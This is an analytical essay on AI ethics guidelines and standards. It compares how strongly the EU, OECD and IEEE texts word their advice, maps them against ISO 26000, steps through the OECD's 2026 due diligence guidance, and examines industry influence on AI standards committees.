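Privacy has the highest share of requirements and transparency the lowest. Lewis and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the law probably accounts for much of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied for almost a year when the guidelines came out, so the experts could write "must" about personal data without adding much to what organisations already had to do. The later assessment list notes that some of its data protection measures are mandatory under that regulation. In 2019 there was no comparable law on explaining AI decisions in general.

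The expert group also faced a technical difficulty. In the assessment list, it concedes that it "is not always possible" to explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposes traceability, auditability and open communication about a system's capabilities as substitutes. Drafters who doubt that anyone can meet a demand have good reason to write "should" rather than "must". The only transparency requirement is probably that AI systems "must be identifiable as such", which is also one of the easiest things in the section to do.

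The privacy statements use strong verbs, but some are easier to check than others. One requires AI systems to guarantee privacy throughout their life cycle, which no auditor could confirm. Another requires organisations to test and document their data sets and processes at each step, from planning to deployment, and an auditor could quickly check at least the documentation.

In *Ethically Aligned Design*, four of the seven statements on human rights are requirements, compared with one of the nine on effectiveness (IEEE's heading for whether a system does its job properly). Of its three statements on transparency, one is a requirement, one is a recommendation and one is unspecified. In the OECD text, 13 of the 19 statements concern transparency or robustness, while accountability has a single sentence. The OECD count includes the five principles for AI actors but not the advice to governments.

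Lewis and colleagues read the EU's requirements as a sign that certification or enforcement might follow. The EU did adopt a binding AI Act in 2024, but that does not show that the expert group chose its verbs with a law in mind. Lewis and colleagues point out that the group never explained how it decided between "must" and "should", and that differences in style within the EU and IEEE texts may come from having many authors. If so, part of the contrast between headings could reflect who drafted which section. There are only six statements on privacy and nine on transparency, so changing a couple of verbs would shift the percentages considerably, though hardly enough to put transparency ahead.

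### Classifying statements from current texts

The method is simple enough to try on newer wording, and the attempt quickly shows how much judgement it takes.

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that "AI actors should implement mechanisms and safeguards". This is a recommendation because the verb is "should" and the sentence names who is to act. The sentence also gives human oversight as an example and lists three sources of risk: uses outside a system's intended purpose, intentional misuse and unintentional misuse. A coder might count one recommendation here, or three, since a company could have a safeguard against intentional misuse and none against unintentional misuse. In the OECD text this choice affects only the total, but in a document that mixes "must" and "should" it would also change the share of each.

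In the revision, the OECD also added a sentence slightly earlier in the same text: "This also includes addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". It has none of the keywords, so a strict coder would class it as unspecified. But "this" refers to the values that AI actors should respect, so a reader who follows the reference would call the sentence a recommendation. The second reading is better, because the sentence makes little sense alone. Under the first reading, the OECD text would no longer consist entirely of recommendations, even though the OECD had not changed the strength of its wording.

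The EU assessment list is harder to classify. The passage on explainability discussed above says that AI decisions "must be explained to and understood by those directly and indirectly affected". Under the scheme of Lewis and colleagues, the word "must" makes this a requirement, or two, since a decision can be explained without being understood. But the sentence also says "to the extent possible", and the organisation judges what is possible, so a company that explained nothing could argue that it had complied. For an auditor, the statement would work much more like a recommendation. Counting verbs therefore tends to overstate how demanding a document is.

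The same requirement can also change strength as people restate it. Under the EU guidelines, organisations *should* communicate a system's capabilities and limitations in a way that suits its use. In the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, people "must be informed" of those capabilities and limitations. The assessment list turns the requirement into questions about whether the organisation told users. Anyone who quotes the EU position from the summary will make it sound stricter than the expert group did.

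### Whether weak wording is a fault

There are serious reasons for writing "should" instead of "shall" in a document. The most important is that people in different countries have to be able to agree on the text.

Lewis and colleagues trace this difficulty to an older dispute over human rights, on which most AI principles rely. At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, Singapore's delegation criticised the rights in the UN's 1948 declaration as ethnocentric. Advocates of "Asian values" accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted people to interpret them in light of each region's history, culture and religion. This could mean giving more weight to the community and to economic and social rights, and less to individual autonomy. Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that puts relationships before the individual, raises a similar challenge. IEEE conceded in *Ethically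 Aligned Design* that its principles may lean towards Western ethics.

Governments that disagree about autonomy can all accept a recommendation to respect it in a way that suits the context, whereas a requirement to put an individual's consent ahead of a benefit to the community would favour one side of the dispute. In 2019 the G20, whose members include China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. According to Lewis and colleagues, however, its members only "noted" the section on international cooperation and did not adopt it. If some governments hesitated over non-binding advice, fewer would probably have endorsed a set of requirements.

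Weak wording also stays useful for longer. Consensus takes years, and Lewis and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than standards committees can agree. If the OECD had required a particular method of explanation in 2019, it would have designed the rule for systems that sort and predict, and the rule might have made little sense for a chatbot. Phrases such as "consistent with the state of the art" keep a text applicable as the technology changes. They also let a hospital and a music service apply the same principle in proportion to the harm each could do.

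The objection is that nobody can verify compliance. If the hiring company announces that it follows the OECD principles, a buyer has no way to show that it doesn't. A competitor that has spent a year building logs and explanations can make the same announcement, so it gets no credit for the work, and less careful firms have no reason to catch up. Decoupling becomes easy because no firm would be embarrassed by lacking any particular practice. Soft wording may also reflect corporate self-interest, not just cultural modesty. Lewis and colleagues note that a few companies hold the largest data sets and that this imbalance of power may skew how consensus forms, and such companies may prefer advice to obligations.

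Cultural differences are a much stronger argument against setting requirements for some statements than for others. Societies disagree about how to weigh an individual's autonomy against a community's needs, but it is hard to think of a moral tradition that objects to keeping a log or recording a system's error rate. Drafters can therefore leave the value judgement open and still use "shall" to require a record of it. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out a control, but the company must give its reasons in a statement of applicability that an auditor can read.

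Lewis and colleagues similarly suggest that international standards should concentrate on how the parties around an AI system communicate. They identify six roles: data providers, system creators, operators, users, other affected people, and oversight authorities. For each pair of roles, they ask what a standard could usefully cover. The creator of a system could give its operator well-specified limits on bias and effectiveness. Oversight authorities could receive test results in a common format, and affected people could have a standard way to report grievances. Naming the roles would also fix a common weakness of AI guidelines, in which statements such as "AI systems should be fair" leave unclear who is responsible for making them fair.

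The model was preliminary, and the paper reports no trial of it. Under such a standard, the company would have to tell an employer how differently its software ranks men and women, in terms that the employer could compare with a rival product, but it would not have to reduce the difference. An employer could read the figures, buy the software anyway and still meet the standard. Only discrimination law or the employer's own rules could prevent this.

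## How AI guidelines compare with social responsibility standards on paper

Voluntary standards on how companies treat workers, customers and neighbours long predate AI guidelines. They already cover many of the harms that people now associate with AI, such as discrimination in hiring. Their drafters also had to decide how strictly to word their advice, whether to let auditors check compliance, and where people who are harmed can complain, and they made quite different choices.

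### What ISO 26000 contains

ISO 26000 took six years to negotiate. It starts from seven principles, which 26k-estimation lists as accountability, transparency, ethical behaviour, and respect for stakeholder interests, the rule of law, international norms of behaviour and human rights.

Most of the advice comes under seven core subjects. In a brochure on the standard, ISO (2020) lists 36 issues under six of them, and none under governance:

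- organisational governance: how the organisation makes and carries out decisions
- human rights: eight issues, including due diligence, complicity, grievances and discrimination
- labour practices: five issues, including working conditions, social dialogue and training
- the environment: four issues, including pollution and climate change
- fair operating practices: five issues, including corruption, competition and conduct in the value chain
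- consumer issues: seven issues, including fair marketing, safety, complaints and privacy
- community involvement and development: seven issues, including jobs, health and access to technology

An organisation that uses the standard first works out whom its activities affect and which issues matter most in its case. It then builds the relevant advice into its policies, training and communications, and reviews the results regularly. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would probably start with discrimination, privacy and employment relationships.

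*It's Crystal Clear* (2010), published by ANSI, the US member of ISO, explains that certifiers have nothing to audit in ISO 26000, the social responsibility standard, because its advice is worded with "should". ISO says that any offer to certify an organisation to the standard misrepresents its purpose.

According to the scope published by ISO (2010), the standard is also not intended for regulatory or contractual use, or as a basis for legal actions or complaints. It should not be treated as an "international standard" for the purposes of the World Trade Organization, where governments can more easily defend trade restrictions that follow such standards. Countries can still write more demanding national standards. ISO confirmed the 2010 text in March 2025, after a review that it opened in October 2024.

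### The older standards beside the AI documents

Five other documents on responsible business are worth comparing with ISO 26000.

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which date from 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies that operate across borders. They cover human rights, labour, the environment, bribery, consumers, disclosure, technology, competition and tax (OECD, 2023). The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, set out what governments must do to protect people from abuse by companies, and what companies should do to respect human rights. The UN Global Compact is a programme that companies join by committing to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption.

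Organisations can be certified to the other two standards, ISO 14001 and SA8000. ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and ISO published a new edition in 2026. According to DNV's *New edition of ISO 14001 published*, holders of older certificates have until May 2029 to move to it. SA8000 covers working conditions. Its publisher, the non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI), issued a new edition on 1 January 2026. SAI's *Now Available* (2026) lists AI among the changes that affect workers' rights, along with climate change and labour migration.

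| Document | Who it addresses | Strength of wording | Outside verification | Reporting duty | Complaint route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26000 | All organisations | Recommendations | None; ISO rejects certification | None; advises communication | None of its own |
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Multinational companies; governments | Recommendations to companies; duties for governments | None | None; recommends disclosure | National Contact Points |
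| UN Guiding Principles | Governments; all companies | "Must" for some state duties, "should" for companies | None | None; recommends reports on severe risks | Recommends grievance mechanisms; no central body |
| UN Global Compact | Organisations that join | Ten "should" principles | None required | Annual public report | Its office can take up serious allegations |
| ISO 14001 | All organisations | Requirements | Optional certification | Records for auditors | None of its own |
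| SA8000 | Employers | Requirements | Optional certification | Records for auditors | Grievance mechanism at the employer |
| EU AI guidelines | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Mixed | None | None | None of its own |
| OECD AI Principles | AI actors; governments | Recommendations | None | None for companies | None of its own |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* | Engineers and other professionals | Mixed | None | None | None of its own |
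| UNESCO Recommendation | Mainly governments | Mostly recommendations | None | Reports by member states | None of its own |
| NIST framework | Organisations that build or use AI | Descriptions of outcomes | None | None | None of its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that build or use AI | Requirements | Optional certification | Records for auditors | Channel at the organisation, if it adopts that control |

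Most of the AI documents, like ISO 26000, give advice that nobody outside the organisation checks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the exception because it sets requirements that outside auditors can check, as ISO 14001 does.

SA8000 is also certifiable, but it leaves the employer less discretion. DNV's *SA8000 Certification* describes requirements that protect workers' rights and ensure fair and safe conditions, managed through a performance-based system. An employer therefore cannot use its own risk assessment to make safe conditions a low priority. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has much more freedom to choose its controls and decide what counts as a fair result. According to DNV's *Revision of SA8000*, the new SA8000 also has a more accessible grievance mechanism, though DNV sells certification and has a commercial interest in presenting the revision favourably.

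Only the Global Compact requires companies to report publicly. It can remove those that do not, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check the reports.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

The OECD Guidelines are unusual in having a government-backed complaint procedure. They are not legally binding on companies, but they do bind the governments that sign them, according to *OECD Guidelines* by OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups. Each of these governments has to run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints.

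The OECD describes the procedure in a note to its 2026 guidance on AI. Any person or organisation can bring a case to the contact point of the country where a company operates or has its base, and the case can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world. The contact point offers mediation or a similar procedure, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. When the case ends, the contact point must issue a final statement, which can include recommendations.

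Suppose the hiring software company operates in several countries, and a group of rejected applicants believes that the software ranks older people lower. They could ask a contact point to mediate. The contact point could not fine the company, award damages or force the company to take part. But the applicants would not need to prove that anyone broke the law, and buyers and journalists could read the final statement.

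Such a case has been easier to bring since June 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2023 update of the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* lists due diligence on developing, financing, selling and using technology among that month's changes. In *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, Ingrams nevertheless considered the update's expectations of governments weak. Governments run the contact points, so an applicant's chances may depend partly on the country.

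The complaint procedure also bears on the main objection to soft wording in AI guidelines, that nobody can hold a company to it. The OECD Guidelines consist of recommendations too, but the procedure lets an outsider name a company and ask it to account for itself. ISO 26000 is also worded as recommendations, but it rules out complaints altogether.

### Why ISO's AI committee turned to ISO 26000

ISO's AI ethics group had to avoid adopting any specific set of values, so it could not easily build on the existing AI principles. The EU's guidelines are based on its Charter of Fundamental Rights, and IEEE's may lean towards Western ethics. National standards bodies with other traditions could reasonably have objected to using either.

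ISO had already turned the issues in ISO 26000 into ISO Guide 82, a guide for committees writing standards on any subject. This gave the AI group a ready-made checklist, so it could ask which social responsibility issues AI raises without first settling which moral tradition was right.

ISO's work still involved values, since ISO 26000 recommends respect for human rights and for international norms of behaviour, but it had the advantage that ISO's members had already accepted them. The standard also advises organisations to take account of cultural, legal and economic differences, and it treats community involvement as a separate subject. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this could help multinationals deal with differences in ethical outlook. A company would consult the people affected in each place instead of applying a single ranking of values everywhere.

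### Mapping AI statements onto ISO 26000

Lewis and colleagues matched each normative statement they had extracted from the OECD, EU and IEEE texts to the issues in ISO 26000 to see how much of social responsibility the AI documents covered. They put statements about designing or developing AI that fitted no particular issue under organisational governance.

| ISO 26000 core subject | OECD | EU | IEEE |
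|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Human rights | 13 | 41 | 32 |
| Consumer issues | 3 | 30 | 21 |
| Labour practices | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The environment | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Fair operating practices | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Community involvement and development | 4 | 5 | 12 |

One statement can count under several issues. For example, a statement that people should be able to contest an AI decision could count under "resolving grievances", a human rights issue, and under complaints, a consumer issue. The 68 EU statements therefore produce 105 entries, the 43 IEEE statements 75, and the 19 OECD statements 25, so the figures are not shares of a document.

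Human rights and consumer issues have by far the most entries, partly because of this overlap. In the EU column, 19 of the 41 human rights entries concern grievances, and 18 of the 30 consumer entries concern customer service and complaints. Lewis and colleagues explain that statements on transparency, accountability and privacy tended to match both issues. A log of past decisions would help a rejected applicant support a complaint, but it does not give them anywhere to take it. The EU guidelines can therefore score highly on grievances without having a complaint route of their own.

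None of the three documents had any statements on working conditions, fundamental rights at work, corruption or fair competition. Lewis and colleagues found the thin coverage of labour worrying because of fears that automation would disrupt employment. They had the same concern about fair operating practices, since a few multinationals dominate AI. They were less worried about the environment, where they thought the perceived link with computing was relatively simple. That judgement is harder to defend now that the electricity and water used by data centres are a public issue.

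The labour figure for the OECD needs some caution because the count leaves out the advice to governments, which covers jobs and skills. The broader conclusion has some outside support. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2018 study by the digital rights group Access Now, which found that European proposals for regulating AI neglected access to work, collective harms, and communities that do not use AI but are subject to its decisions.

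ISO 26000 also has gaps. Fifteen EU statements ended up under governance because they did not clearly fit any other issue, which suggests that the 2010 standard could supplement an AI guideline but not replace it.

### The OECD's 2026 guidance, step by step

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to AI. It addresses companies that develop or operate AI systems, companies in any industry that use them, and suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and money. The guidance is voluntary and has six steps, which companies are meant to carry out continuously and often at the same time.

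Suppose the hiring software company buys labelled training data from a contractor abroad and sells its product to employers in several countries. The OECD includes CV-sorting software in a list of potentially high-risk uses drawn from other frameworks, so the company has good reason to look closely.

In step 1, the company embeds responsible conduct in its policies and management. It commits to the OECD's AI Principles, makes a senior manager responsible for due diligence, and sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk. It gives staff a way to raise concerns and tells its contractor and customers what it expects of them. It may also change how it rewards sales staff so that they do not lose money by turning away a dangerous customer.

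Step 2 is to identify and assess harms. The company lists its systems, reviews its test results, and consults applicants, trade unions and outside experts. It then works out how it is involved in each harm, because its responsibilities depend on this. The OECD illustrates the three kinds of involvement with invented companies:

- Causing: Company V trains a model on its users' private data and fails to stop the model from leaking it. The hiring company would be in the same position if its own software exposed applicants' records.
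- Contributing: Company X sells a system for monitoring workers to a business with a reported fine for union busting, which uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The hiring company would be in a similar position if it sold software without safeguards to an employer known to discriminate.
- Directly linked: Company Y buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. The hiring company's contractor might treat its own labellers just as badly.

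A company contributes to a harm only if its part in it is substantial. In a variation on the second case, Company X gives its system to a university for research, and the university also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. The OECD does not consider Company X to have substantially facilitated the monitoring, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave cause for concern. A company's link to a harm may also become a contribution over time, for example if the hiring company keeps buying from the contractor and does nothing about the harm to the labellers.

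The company then decides which harms to deal with first, based on how grave each one is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right, and how likely it is. If the company finds that the software ranks older applicants lower for no good reason, that harm would probably come near the top, since it could affect thousands of people, many of whom have already lost a job to someone else.

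In step 3, the company stops, prevents or reduces the harms. It might correct the training data, withdraw the ranking feature until tests show that the gap has closed, and write conditions of use into its contracts. If the harm comes from a business partner, the company is expected to use its leverage and to end the relationship only as a last resort. For example, it could offer the contractor a longer contract in return for better conditions, or stop providing updates to an employer that misuses the software.

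Step 4 is to track whether these measures work. The company monitors the rankings in use, checks on the contractor, and reviews whether its consultations reached the right people at the right time. It may also commission an outside audit.

In step 5, communication, the company publishes the significant risks it found, how it chose its priorities, what it did and what the results were. It can withhold commercially sensitive information, which will often include what rivals or critics most want to see.

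Step 6 is to remedy harm. If the company caused or contributed to the harm, it should try to restore the people affected to the position they would otherwise have been in. It could reconsider rejected applicants if the post is still open, compensate others, apologise, or withdraw the software. If the company is only directly linked to the harm, as with the labellers' treatment, it should press the contractor to provide a remedy. The OECD lists courts, ombudspersons and National Contact Points among the bodies that can help.

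With these steps in place, the company could not easily adopt a fairness principle without making someone responsible for it. But the practical examples are not a checklist, and many begin with "consider" or include "where appropriate". The OECD calls due diligence "a standard of improvement", not perfection. Nobody certifies the result, so a company could still complete all six steps mainly on paper.

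### The dispute over naming risks

OECD Watch, whose members spent two years pressing for a strong text, criticised the guidance for failing to identify "the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". The group wanted a list of harms to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, with worked examples. It also objected that the OECD had not addressed government use of AI, especially by repressive governments.

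Trade unions made a similar complaint. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, calls the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It argues that concrete recommendations on specific risks would have let workers compare a company's practice with OECD standards. It also regrets that the guidance leaves out collective bargaining and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work.

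Both groups overstate parts of their case. The invented Company X's customer uses AI against union organisers, and Company Y's supplier harms its labellers. The OECD recommends involving workers and unions at several steps, and warns companies against letting governments use AI to repress peaceful protest. TUAC says stakeholders have no role in monitoring, but an example under step 1 is a plan to let them assess and monitor how the company carries out its processes. However, these points are scattered through the text, so a reader looking for the main risks of workplace AI would have to piece them together.

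In its defence, the OECD says it takes "a risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen". Lists of risks do date quickly. The guidance gives the example of a chatbot that recommends self-harm, which hardly anyone would have thought to list in 2019. A list can also encourage companies to check only what is on it.

Under a risk-based approach, which is easily confused with a risk-agnostic one, a company deals with the most severe and likely harms first. The case for this is strong, particularly for general-purpose AI, where a single developer may be linked to harms through thousands of customers and cannot investigate them all. Without priorities, it might well start with whatever was easiest to fix. Ranking harms by severity and likelihood also makes the company consider the damage to other people, not only its own legal costs. OECD Watch itself credits the guidance with bringing this approach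 to AI.

But a company can rank harms by severity and still start from a published list, so the argument for setting priorities does not justify leaving the list out. A small firm with no human rights specialist may never think about its contractor's labellers, and would then leave harms to them out of its ranking. The OECD could have put the risks in a dated annex and revised it as the technology changed. It seems to have accepted part of this argument. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from Australia's contact point (AusNCP), describes an online tool to help companies understand AI risks, which the OECD planned to launch in mid-2026 and keep updated. OECD Watch expected the tool to include models for particular risks and groups of users.

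### Whether the guidance fills the gaps of 2019

The OECD guidance makes its biggest advance on remedy and stakeholder engagement, where the OECD itself sees gaps in other frameworks. Its tables of related provisions list 18 other frameworks under step 1, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and IEEE 7000. Under step 6, which covers remedy, they list only seven, and none of those three is among them. The guidance may also affect complaints, because the OECD expects contact points to draw on it when they handle cases under the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises.

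Community involvement, another weak area in 2019, is now part of all six steps. But the OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems cannot consult people about each one, and that engagement on a particular product may be feasible only in some high-risk cases.

The guidance's coverage of labour goes well beyond that of the three older documents, particularly for people who label data and workers whom AI systems monitor. The main omission, which TUAC identified, is that the guidance doesn't specify what companies should protect, although it says they should talk to unions.

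Coverage of the environment is patchier. The OECD guidance mentions data centres that use too much water and suggests including energy consumption in staff evaluations, but leaves mining raw materials and manufacturing hardware components to separate guidance. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls it the only government-backed framework that looks at the entire AI value chain, but this is true only if the value chain excludes mining and hardware manufacturing.

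Fair competition remains the largest gap. The OECD guidance discusses competition law mainly as a limit on how far companies may cooperate on due diligence. It acknowledges that a few developers and chip makers are so important that customers may be unable to leave them, but treats this concentration as a convenience because buyers can check a few large suppliers instead of everyone else. If the hiring company depended on one of those developers for its underlying model and found a serious problem there, the OECD's advice would be to report the situation internally, keep monitoring the supplier, and reconsider the relationship when circumstances change.

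## Who is consulted when documents are drafted and when systems are built

The large companies that dominate AI development also help write many of the documents on how to develop AI responsibly. Officials, academics, trade unions and campaigners take part too, and the mix depends on who issues the document. A company can also consult people of its choosing later, when it builds a particular system.

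### How drafters agree on a text

The European Commission chose the members of the EU expert group, who revised their ethics guidelines after a public consultation. Neither countries nor outside organisations voted on the text, so a seat in the group mattered a great deal. According to the investigative article *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) struggled to get a seat and got one only when a subsidiary union withdrew to make room. Internal documents described in the article show that officials had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer company representatives.

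The article also reports that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These ties are a reason for caution, but they do not show how the members argued in meetings. An EU spokesperson defended the group's range of expertise and views, and said it had few ethicists because it did not work only on ethics. That explanation is partly fair, since the group also wrote policy advice, but the 2019 guidelines were entirely about ethics.

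IEEE drafted *Ethically Aligned Design* by consultation, and attributed the text's possible Western slant to its membership and to holding its discussions in English. IEEE puts its formal standards, such as IEEE 7000, to a ballot. At least 75% of the voting group must return a vote, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Voters are individuals or organisations, depending on the project, and countries have no vote.

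The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, SC 42, takes its experts from national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI or France's AFNOR. The experts negotiate a draft in working groups until the group's convenor judges that they have reached consensus. The national bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

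The European committee JTC 21 works in a similar way. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set it up in June 2021, and it is writing the standards that support the EU AI Act. A text goes through these steps:

1. An expert joins a national standards body, usually for a fee, and the body appoints the expert to JTC 21.
2. Working groups write the draft. Here the experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
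3. The national delegations take the committee's decisions by simple majority, as CEN explains, with one vote per country.
4. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body.
5. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
6. The Commission reviews the finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

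*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI, completed the last step in October 2026.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who else attended or whom they work for. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

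Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work around this for *Bias baked in* (2025) by searching LinkedIn and other websites for people who mentioned JTC 21. It found 143, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones. Most European firms had a single representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

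The campaigners' count is informative but rough, because they may have found fewer than half of the committee's members. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the committee at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. The count may also overrepresent consultants, who have an obvious motive to advertise their membership when civil servants have much less of one, although the campaigners saw no reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online.

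The European Commission gave a very different account in February 2026, when it replied to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had told the campaigners that industry was still in the majority.

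The two sets of figures may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample were counted as independents, the company share would fall from 55% to 38%, leaving 62% for everyone else. Which label is fairer depends on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to disclose publicly. The Commission's reply also omits the questionnaire's response rate, and the results are on a platform outsiders cannot access.

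Some national bodies publish the names of their AI committee members, which is better evidence than a LinkedIn search. These committees also matter more, because they decide how each country votes.

| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, partial count | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
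| Britain (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

These counts all come from Corporate Europe Observatory, but the three national ones are consistent with each other, and anyone can check them against the published lists. Given these counts, companies are unlikely to be a minority where the votes are decided.

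There is less information about SC 42. When the campaigners looked, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The only survey of ISO membership they could cite dates from 2004, long before SC 42 existed. It found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. Academics have sometimes held senior posts too. David Filip of Trinity College Dublin was convenor of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness and head of the Irish delegation when he wrote the 2020 paper on AI standards with Lewis and colleagues.

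Membership lists also may not show who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed its business and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same manager. Both spoke anonymously, but a named source, Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company in another country's delegation. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, so one employer can influence several national votes.

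### Cost, expertise and access to documents

Participants usually pay a membership fee to their national body and cover their own travel and hotels. They also need a lot of time. According to Lund University's *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 had five working groups, 11 published standards and 32 more in progress. A company with several full-time standards officers can follow all of this, but a charity with one part-time expert can follow only a few drafts. One expert from a non-profit organisation said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

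EU law offsets some of the disadvantage. It recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and the Commission gives them grants. These grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the workers' organisation ETUC, but they have to cover all their work on standards, and AI is a small part of that. None of the four can vote in JTC 21, but they have some influence over drafts because the small-business organisation convenes the working group that writes the standards on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness.

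The four organisations have less access at ISO and IEC, where they have no automatic right to take part. This affects European standards too, because more than a third of those that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. A trade union that joins the discussion in Brussels may find that much of the wording has already been settled at meetings it could not attend.

Outsiders also have trouble reading finished standards, since most standards bodies sell them. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) pointed out that European standards can acquire law-like force without democratic debate or full publication in the Official Journal. The EU's Court of Justice eased the publication problem in March 2024, when it required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues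 that this does not extend to drafts, agendas and minutes, because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the time the public can read a standard for free, it is too late to influence it except through the public enquiry.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open.

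In October 2026 the Commission also proposed speeding up standards work and giving smaller companies more representation, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports. Faster procedures would require fewer years of commitment from volunteers but might leave them less time to read each draft. Including more small companies would make the committees less dependent on a few multinationals, but it would not add people who are subject to AI decisions.

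### The negotiation of ISO 26000

ISO drafted its social responsibility standard quite differently. It divided the experts into six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group for services, support, research and others. National bodies could nominate experts from each group. ISO also sought a balance between developing and developed countries, and paired the standards bodies of Brazil and Sweden to lead the work. More than 90 countries took part.

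Trade unions and consumer groups therefore had a recognised place in the drafting from the start, whereas in JTC 21 they depend on EU grants and on getting into national committees full of companies. Poorer countries also had a share in the leadership. JTC 21 is a European committee, so countries outside Europe have no vote in it, even if their companies must later meet its standards to sell there.

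ISO conceded in the foreword to ISO 26000 that the balance was incomplete, because a lack of resources and the need to speak English had kept some groups from participating fully. National bodies, not the six groups, cast the final votes. ISO had decided before the drafting began that nobody would be certified to the standard, so its lack of requirements can't be blamed on the mix of participants. Still, six groups might have found it much harder to agree on requirements worded with "shall".

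### Whether companies have too much influence

The European Commission defends a strong industry presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how companies build and test AI systems, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. A committee without such people might demand a test that nobody can carry out. The Commission also rejected applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to standards committees, since these rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

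This is a good argument for including companies, but a weaker one for letting them outnumber everybody else. An engineer at the hiring company knows better than a trade unionist how to measure the gap between the software's rankings of men and women, but has no special authority on how large a gap is acceptable. JTC 21 has to deal with such questions because its standards are meant to show compliance with fundamental rights, which the EU had never before used product standards to do, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024). Expertise in discrimination law is as relevant here as expertise in software, and the committee has less of it. The conflict-of-interest argument also does not count against the campaigners' more modest demands, because publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone.

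It is harder to show that companies have changed what the standards require. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer "best practice rather than enforceable requirements". An expert who worked on both committees blamed industry lobbying for the number of ISO/IEC standards that contain only recommendations. But governments also ask for soft wording, as the OECD and G20 principles show, so companies cannot be the only cause.

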